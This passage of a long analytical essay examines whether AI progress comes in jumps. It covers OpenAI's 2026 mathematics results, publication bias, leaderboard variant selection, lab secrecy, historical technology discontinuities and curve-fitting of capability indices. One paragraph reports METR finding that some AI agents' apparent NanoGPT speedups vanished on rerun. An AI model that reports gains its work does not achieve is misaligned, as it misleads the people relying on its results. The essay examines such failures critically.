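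The same gap appeared on August 1, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI said the tokens cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean per problem. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

### Hundreds of results in one day

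On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) called the release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. One paper proves the unique games conjecture, a central statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another establishes the first zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers.

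The papers came out on one day, but their dates span about two weeks. Five that Häggström mentions, on how fluids spread through random materials, are dated September 23 or 24. The zeta-function paper is dated September 30, and a paper on Hilbert's tenth problem is dated October 6, the day of release. Releasing them together made about two weeks of results look like a single event. These are manuscript dates, so the model may have found some proofs earlier.

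This time outsiders learned something about the failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and the model produced results on 372 of them, or around 9%. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

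The number 372 therefore depends partly on how many problems OpenAI chose to try. If it had given the same model 400 similar problems, it would have had about 37 results. Leech and colleagues also give a figure that depends less on that choice. The release includes apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

The failures affect the cost as well. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt used as much, then the full cost of a result was

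3 hours × 4,000 ÷ 372 ≈ 32 hours.

That is still very little for an open research problem. OpenAI also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The zeta-function result was an exception and probably took much more computation.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the failure rate, the procedure or the model's training. The count of attempted problems addresses the failure rate, but OpenAI published no failed proofs, which would show where the model goes wrong. It did publish prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

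Even experts found it hard to tell how much was new. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the unique games conjecture for years. She found the proof nearly impossible to read without help from AI, its central construction new and bizarre, and its citations often irrelevant. A reader who can't follow a proof's citations can't easily judge how far it goes beyond earlier work.

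### The Yang–Mills proof and the dispute over credit

On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, meaning that it has a consistent mathematical definition. The theory underlies the standard account of the forces between elementary particles. Proving its existence is a key part of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

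The lab had held this result for much longer than the others it announced that day. The dates in the table come from 张's *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (2026) and, for the Navier–Stokes problem, The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

| Result | AI produced it | OpenAI announced it | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of smooth fluid flow (Navier–Stokes, with an external force) | September 5 | September 8 | 3 |
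| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | September 9 | October 26 | 47 |
| Existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks | September 18 | October 26 | 38 |
| Disproof of the exponential time hypothesis | October 16 | October 26 | 10 |
| Local smoothing conjecture, on how waves focus | October 18 | October 26 | 8 |

Part of the 47 days went to checking, since OpenAI did not have a Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof until October 16. The proof itself took longer to come out. Only five physicists outside OpenAI had been able to read it when the company made the announcement, according to Lausson (2026), in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve*. An advisory group of nine mathematicians demanded immediate publication. The physicists released part of the material on November 10 and the rest on November 25, eleven weeks after the model had produced the proof.

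The five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, explained their findings in a statement on November 25. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) says that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". The physicists also found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

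The proof is therefore sound, but a newcomer who read only OpenAI's material would underestimate how much of the proof came from earlier human research. Missing citations make a result look like a larger leap than it was. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as raw research data that outside experts would help turn into understanding. By that standard, credit for the proof was still unsettled when the public heard about it.

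The Navier–Stokes result had already led to a fight over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on related problems with the help of several AI models. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster said they had a formally verified proof of an earlier result on August 22. OpenAI said it started on September 1, after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved, and had its result 88 hours later. It used about 10,000 agents. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that the company denied any ties to other research.

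Whatever happened in private, by OpenAI's own account a rumor of success influenced which problems it chose. Knowing that a problem has a solution within reach is valuable, and it is another earlier step that readers can't see in the final proof.

### Old capabilities and new ones

ChatGPT comes closest to the picture of slow accumulation inside and a sudden leap outside. OpenAI had had the underlying model for most of a year before the release gave everyone else an easy way to use it. R1 is a more mixed case, because DeepSeek's reasoning models were improving quickly, but toward a level that OpenAI had already reached.

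AlexNet was an advance in capability. The 2011 contests had shown the method's promise, but no earlier program had come near AlexNet's error rate on ImageNet. OpenAI's mathematics results reflect fast progress as well as a change in access. Within 15 months, AI went from the minimum gold-medal score in a student contest to hundreds of results on open research problems. The pace continued after October. The September 30 paper had shown that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. On November 20, Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

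OpenAI's staff learned of some of these results only shortly before the public did. They had worked on the model for much longer, but couldn't know whether it would solve a particular problem until they tried it. On September 1, nobody at OpenAI had a Navier–Stokes proof, and a week later the proof was public.

Outsiders also had some warning. After the ten results in August and the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, a larger release was plausible. Palazzolo reported in September, in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, that another major result was near. A mathematician who had followed every step would have been less surprised by the October release than one who had stopped paying attention after the false claims of 2025.

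### Why famous cases mislead

These four cases can't show how often AI progress jumps, because they are famous for having surprised people. Replacing ChatGPT with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, would make fast capability gains look more common. A fairer sample would also include announcements that came to nothing, such as the GPT-5 claims of October 2025, and large improvements that nobody outside the field noticed.

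Hindsight creates a second problem. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the endings as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Someone who knows that AlexNet won may likewise overestimate how clearly the traffic-sign contest pointed to that win.

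Suppose 40 research groups had each won a contest in 2011 with a promising method, and only one of those methods went on to transform the field. A historian who starts from that method finds its contest win and concludes that its success was predictable. But a forecaster in 2011 who bet on all 40 methods would have been wrong 39 times. To judge how informative an early result was, we have to count the similar results that didn't lead to a breakthrough.

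DeepSeek's failed attempts offer a rare look at such dead ends. In 2024 many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on tree search or on rewards for individual steps. Both methods had worked before. AlphaGo won its matches using tree search, and in a 2023 OpenAI paper, step-by-step rewards beat rewards for the final answer. If R1 had used tree search, a historian could easily have traced it back to AlphaGo, and that history would look as natural as the one that now runs through group-relative policy optimization.

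People also revise their memories of what they expected. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who respond to each new achievement by saying that no one ever denied AI could do it, when they had denied it themselves. He recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most skeptical colleagues would have taken AI solutions to Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. We can be sure what someone expected only if they wrote down their prediction in advance.

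Any jump has precursors if you go back far enough, so finding them doesn't show that performance improved gradually. ChatGPT draws on work from 2017, and the Yang–Mills proof rests on decades of physics. Historians can trace every component of AlexNet to earlier work, some of it from 1989, but the best error rate on ImageNet still fell by 10.5 points in a year.

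## How publication and release choices shape the public record

DeepSeek's list of failed approaches is unusual because most failures never appear in print. Before the public hears about an experiment, a researcher has to write it up, reviewers have to accept the paper and, at a company, managers have to approve its release. Then a journalist has to find it interesting. Disappointing results are usually less likely than good ones to pass each step, although a company may hide its best results from competitors.

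### Results that nobody writes up

To measure how many results go unpublished, we need a list of experiments made before the results came in. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, used one from a US program that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. They could trace what became of all 221 studies in their sample.

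Among the social science studies summarized in EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), about 60% of those with strong results had appeared in print, but only 20% of those with null results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, adds that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Of every 100 null results, then, about 80 didn't reach print, and about 67 of those 80 never became a manuscript that an editor could see.

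Editors may still be partly responsible for unpublished negative results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) points out that researchers who don't write them up may be responding to what journals prefer. Neil Malhotra of Stanford GSB mentions nine researchers who turned to other experiments instead, and two who eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses with different evidence.

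Lee argues that leaving failed experiments unpublished used to make sense, because finding a report of one often took more effort than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search such reports quickly. But Lee has no data showing that a large archive of failures would help, and warns that a preliminary run may fail because of a choice in the code. For example, Prime Intellect's agents tested some optimizers at an unsuitable learning rate, and those results would be misleading in such an archive.

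### How often published papers report success

*“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) found that, of 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis, 84% reported full or partial support for it. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. The odds of a positive result were about twice as high in computer science as in space science, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no difference.

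In a later count of more than 4,600 papers, Fanelli found that the share reporting positive results rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* notes that the number of negative results did not fall. They became a smaller part of a growing literature.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, a format in which some journals accept a study before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in 44% of 71 Registered Reports. This gap is better evidence of bias than a high share of positive results alone, since scientists may be good at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be true.

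Unpublished null results alone would probably not produce a gap this large. Suppose 44 of 100 studies succeed, and journals publish 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures, as in the survey program. The published record would then contain about 26 successes and 11 failures, making it 70% positive. For it to be 96% positive, successes would have to be about 30 times as likely as failures to be published. Some researchers may have tried several analyses until one gave a positive result, which Scheel and colleagues also consider a plausible cause. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, in which case the gap overestimates the bias.

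### Weak baselines and missing failures in machine learning

Machine learning has no equivalent of the survey program's complete list, but one subfield has had a thorough audit. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) studied papers that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Engineers already have standard numerical methods for this, so a neural network is useful mainly if it is faster. Of 82 papers that made the comparison, 76 reported beating the standard method and four reported losing to it.

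By McGreivy and Hakim's criteria, 60 of the 76 papers that reported a win, or 79%, used a weak baseline. A common mistake was to compare the speed of a fairly inaccurate neural network with that of a standard program set to very high accuracy. The standard program can also run much faster at lower accuracy, so changing that setting alone could make it look hundreds of times faster in such a comparison.

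McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One reported speedup of up to 1,000-fold shrank to sevenfold. In another case, a network reported to be 24 times faster was actually 10 times slower.

They also examined what researchers leave out. One popular type of network is well known to be slower than standard methods on these problems, but in a sample of 60 papers about it, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract and 12% mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that reported outperforming standard methods, 80% said so in the abstract. In a wider sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones.

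These numbers come from one subfield, whose researchers often lacked expertise in the older methods. They don't measure how common exaggeration is in papers on language models, although Wen and colleagues found the same problem with badly tuned baselines when they retested optimizers.

*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) reports that in published studies applying machine learning to science, larger samples tend to go with lower accuracy, although in theory a properly trained model should not become less accurate with more data. This pattern is another sign of selection, because the results of small studies vary more by chance, and if only the impressive ones get published, small studies will look most accurate.

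Researchers who want to report a failure have few places to do it. *Position* (2024), a call for more negative results in machine learning, lists a workshop named "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" and an online journal with little recent activity. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposes that reviewers judge papers without seeing the results, but concedes that the field is short of good reviewers. That shortage has probably worsened, as Lee reports that submissions to ICLR, a leading conference, rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026.

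### Scores without error bars

A reader can allow for luck only if a paper gives the uncertainty of its results. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) examined more than ten papers reporting scores on a popular reading test. None gave a confidence interval or a statistical test, and most gave only the best model's score without mentioning how many experiments the team had run. Even a confidence interval may be hard to interpret. *NIPS* (2018), a review of papers from the conference of that name, found that none of the papers with confidence intervals explained how they were calculated.

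The habit has continued with large language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests.

The missing error bars can be large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that affects how a model words its answers. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. DeepSeek-R1 led OpenAI's o1 on that test by 0.6 points, less than a fifth of what one problem is worth.

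If a model has an even chance on each of 30 independent problems, its score has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 9.1 percentage points.

A team that ran the test five times and published the best score would gain about 11 points on average from luck alone. Averaging the five runs would remove this bias and cut the noise by more than half.

### Choosing which tests to report

AI researchers use benchmark scores to define progress. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this to the late 1980s, when disappointed US government funders pushed researchers toward tasks with measurable results. Scores give a quick, clear measure of progress, while scientists can take years to agree on whether a theory is useful. However, researchers who can choose the benchmark can also influence the result.

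*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selective reporting can mislead, using a deliberately useless method for classifying data such as heartbeats. The method did worse than a standard baseline on most of the archive's datasets but slightly better on a few. A mock paper reported accurate results for 20 datasets on which the method won. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that the choice of datasets can distort a comparison even when more datasets are reported.

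A team can report results selectively without being dishonest. It may drop a benchmark because the test is expensive, old or full of errors, and may notice those faults sooner when its model does badly. A company announcing a new model faces the same temptation and can choose from dozens of benchmarks. A capability index helps only if outsiders can run the tests that the company left out.

### The best of 27 variants

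Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores for a leaderboard, which became one of the most widely quoted rankings in AI, partly because the requests are always new.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, using data on about 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model and could publish the score of just one. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10. The audit found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

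Suppose that Meta's 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise. The chance that all 27 fall below a given level is the chance that one does, raised to the power of 27. For the highest score to have an even chance of staying below a level, a single variant needs a chance of

0.5^(1/27) ≈ 97.5%.

That level is 1.95 standard errors above the true score. The average of the highest score is slightly greater, because it is sometimes very high:

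expected best of 27 = true score + 2.0 × standard error.

The standard error depends on the number of votes. To see how much scores vary, the Cohere researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that this was ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals were about ±21 points, implying a standard error of about 11. But selecting the highest of several scores inflates the result even when the noise is ordinary. At that noise level, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

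Arena's own estimate of the bias is smaller, at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 scores should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so Arena's figure implies a standard error of about 5 points. With 27 variants, the gain would be about 10 points.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. A 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is too large for noise, so the variants would have to differ greatly in quality. In a second experiment, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 38 points apart, at 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

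If the variants differ in quality, choosing the top scorer also finds a better model. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement noise has the same standard deviation. The top scorer of 27 would then score about 28 points above average. About 14 of those points would reflect a better model, and the other 14 would be luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Arena's operators emphasized the real improvement. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they said that if testing helps companies give people what they prefer, "that's a positive thing."

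The score also becomes more accurate as new votes come in. If a variant wins on 3,000 votes and then collects 27,000 new ones, the effect of its early luck on the score shrinks to a tenth of what it was. The launch-day score is therefore the most biased, and it is also the one most likely to appear in headlines.

Arena still lets companies test several unreleased variants and shares the results with them privately. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a pre-release score remains preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company also can't stop a public model's test once it begins. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on private variants and permanent publication of every score.

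Llama 4 raised a separate problem, because the version Meta entered on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model, optimized for human preference. More votes could not have corrected the problem, because they would only have made the score more precise for a model people could not download.

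Companies whose models appear in more votes also collect more data they could train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

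### What companies hold back

Academics usually want to publish their successes, but a company that depends on staying ahead of competitors may not. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

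Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who told a newspaper that they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the Transformer papers "for general use now". Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT on it. If Google had followed DeepMind's current publication rules then, it might have kept a valuable advantage, and outsiders would have known less about what was possible.

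The restrictions reportedly affected embarrassing results as well as valuable ones. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding these results would make both companies look better than they were.

DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to wider research (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Labs also have a commercial reason for secrecy. If a lab spends a year finding a better training method, a paper may let competitors copy it in weeks. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's assessment. Security can also justify a delay, since a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards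 helps attackers until the company has fixed the problem.

The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI company, told The Next Web that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* likewise says that private research has slowed the exchange of ideas that once helped the field grow. If five labs each have to discover the same failure, four of them waste their effort. But a lab that can't protect its discoveries has less reason to pay for them, so more openness might not speed up progress.

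Secrecy may also make it harder to keep researchers. In a Zeki Data analysis, reported by Nolan, of research and engineering hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, DeepMind accounted for 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki suggests the publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But competitors were also offering very high pay, and DeepMind was shifting from open-ended research toward its Gemini products, so the data can't show how much the rules mattered.

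The best-known measure of openness is Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The questions and the companies changed between editions, which may explain part of the fall. The index is also a poor measure of selective reporting, because a company can describe a released model in detail without mentioning its failed experiments or the stronger models it has kept private.

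### What reaches the news

Most people see only what journalists report, and journalists often start from the company's own announcement. In a 2014 study of health research, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. They found that much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the releases. When a release presented a correlation as a cause, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate on this point. In AI, there may be no paper to check the release against.

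A lab's setbacks rarely become news unless the lab has publicly promised something. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and said it would arrive the next month. Fortune (2026) reported that Google missed that date and another in mid-July. If Google had announced nothing in May, outsiders could not have known that the model was late. A reader who counts delays in the news will therefore find more at companies that announce early, even if others have just as many.

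### Hidden failures and hidden successes

AI progress looks easier than it is when labs don't publish their failures, and the frontier looks less advanced than it is when they keep successes secret. Suppose a lab tries 100 ideas and 20 of them work, each improving efficiency by 2%. It publishes five of the successes and keeps the other 15 secret, along with all 80 failures. Someone who reads only the five papers sees a success rate of 100%, when the true rate is 20%, and a total gain of about 10% (1.02⁵), when the lab has gained about 49% (1.02²⁰).

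The two errors don't cancel out, because the reader overestimates the chance that the next idea will work but underestimates how good the lab's current methods are. If the lab published its failures but not its other successes, the reader would instead underestimate the success rate, seeing five successes in 85 attempts, or about 6%.

Hidden failures matter most when outsiders want to know how reliably a method or an AI agent works. METR warns that reports of AI contributions to difficult optimization problems are biased toward successes. It had several AI agents try to speed up NanoGPT training. The best scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve during the test, but when METR reran their final code, neither model had improved on the baseline. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real gains, though smaller than their original scores indicated. OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out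 of its September charts, which could distort a success rate in the same way.

Hidden successes matter most when outsiders want to know what the best models can do today. A six-month embargo on a training method can leave them well behind. If efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, in six months. Under this estimate, DeepMind's embargo would put outsiders behind by at most that factor, since other labs publish too and the embargo covers only some papers.

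Unreleased models create a similar gap. If a capability index rises by 14 points a year and a lab releases each model six months after it is ready, the lab's best private model is about 7 points ahead of its best public one. As long as the lag stays the same, outsiders see the correct rate of progress, but six months late.

A changing lag is more misleading than a constant one. If the lag grows from three months to nine over a year, the public sees only six months of progress in that year, and the index rises by 7 points instead of 14. If it shrinks from nine months to three, the public sees 18 months of progress, and the index rises by 21 points. The lab's research moves at the same speed in both cases. A competitor's launch could shorten the lag, and a security problem could lengthen it, so outsiders may see a slowdown or an acceleration that was caused by a company's release schedule.

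## Whether measured progress jumps or climbs steadily

Release schedules can make steady research look like a slowdown or an acceleration, so launch dates alone can't show whether AI progress jumps. We need measurements of many models over several years, preferably including unreleased ones. We also need some idea of how large a jump has to be before it is unusual, and for that we can compare AI with the history of other technologies.

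### Ten jumps worth more than a century each

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects case histories, which the research group expanded until 2020. The group wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their earlier trend, to help judge whether AI might do the same.

For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest structure, and worked out how many years early each new record came. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units would be 100 years of progress in five years, so it came 95 years early.

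*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, in which ten events clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, about 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
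| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| The Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
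| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These figures depend heavily on the measure. The first telegraph cable was two thousand years ahead of the previous trend for sending a short message, but it needed 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers extend from past data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which made it 400 years early on an exponential trend. But the sizes of British warships followed a curve closer to a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply toward a fixed date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

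Some of the jumps began a faster trend, but others did not lead to further progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. By contrast, about 40 years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

The ten events don't show how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain them. On its main page, it counts 38 trends instead of 37 and finds that 12 of them (32%) had at least one clear jump of a century or more. It calls its results a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even in these trends, the clear century-sized jumps supplied only 14% of total progress on average. The collection's two AI trends, image recognition up to AlexNet and the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, had no jump of even ten years.

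The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to find a less biased sample. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), he took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the sample. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 32%, because Sempere relied more on judgment than on measured trends, and Wikipedia's editors are more likely to include an invention that changed things suddenly.

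By this historical standard, AI's jumps look small partly because AI normally progresses so fast. Epoch AI fitted a rate of 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index for models without reasoning, so a ten-year jump would be 60 points, three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An advance worth two years of progress would fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold but could still ruin a company's or government's plans.

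### Smooth for aircraft engineers, sudden for ship passengers

Measured progress can surprise people even when it doesn't jump. The best chess programs improved fairly steadily, but many people were astonished when a computer beat the world champion in 1997. They had been paying attention to whether machines could beat the best human players, and the answer changed only when the programs became strong enough to win.

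A sudden jump on one measure can also come from steady progress on another. The Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. But it couldn't cross the Atlantic, so it had no effect on the record for the crossing. Planes kept gaining speed and range, and when one crossed without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped that day because of years of steady improvement in planes.

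An aircraft engineer could have predicted this, and Grace makes the same point about missiles. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane in the 1950s. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted a huge jump in the speed record once a rocket could fly that far.

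AI Impacts' method measures only departures from a trend. A forecaster also needs to know where the useful threshold lies, as with the 50-step task.

### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so changing the setup alone raised the score by about 30 points.

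It is hard to say how many years of earlier progress this represents, because the test had no previous trend. A benchmark's designers usually choose tasks that current models can't do, so scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise. A reader who followed only ARC-AGI-3 would conclude that AI had gone from incapable to competent in eight months.

A capability index treats such a rise differently. In the kind of statistical model that Epoch AI used to build an index from several mathematics benchmarks,

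chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − difficulty))),

where *a* describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The computer estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together, from all the results at once.

Under this formula, scores on a benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if ability rises at a constant rate. Suppose a test's tasks are all equally hard, and a model's ability rises steadily, taking its score from 1% to 70% in eight months. Its scores at two-month intervals will be about 1%, 4%, 13%, 38% and 70%, with more than 80% of the gain in the last four months. ARC-AGI-3's two scores are therefore compatible with steady progress, but they can't establish it.

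At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI fitted for reasoning models, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises only about 9 points in eight months. But a pooled index also has weaknesses, because researchers build new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and labs train models partly to do well on benchmarks. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, suggests that this may make such indices tend to form straight lines.

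### Eight curves on four measures

To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI's April 2026 study fitted eight curves to each of four measures. The simplest was a straight line. Others bent upward, and the most extreme was a hyperbola like the one for British warships. One used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, which allowed for both a jump in level and a change in slope.

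A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. So Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early results, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases, because more frequent launches can otherwise look like faster progress.

The pair of straight lines predicted best overall on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. However, several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the study doesn't settle whether a forecaster should extend the lines or one of the curves. Extending the lines implies a fast but constant pace, while extending a hyperbola implies that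 progress will become infinitely fast on some date.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this test, models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

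The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. So the evidence that progress has sped up is strong in those fields and weak outside them. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also gives a reason the faster pace may not last. Labs had been devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and that share can't grow forever.

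A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the winning pair of lines, because nobody had released a reasoning model yet. Epoch AI's method imitates forecasting, but Epoch AI chose the eight candidates after the change. Several other things changed in the same few months, including the amount of computation that models used to answer questions, so the study is better evidence of roughly when progress sped up than of why.

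Changing the test can change the measured pace, too. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and added longer ones. According to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raises estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold without any model having improved.

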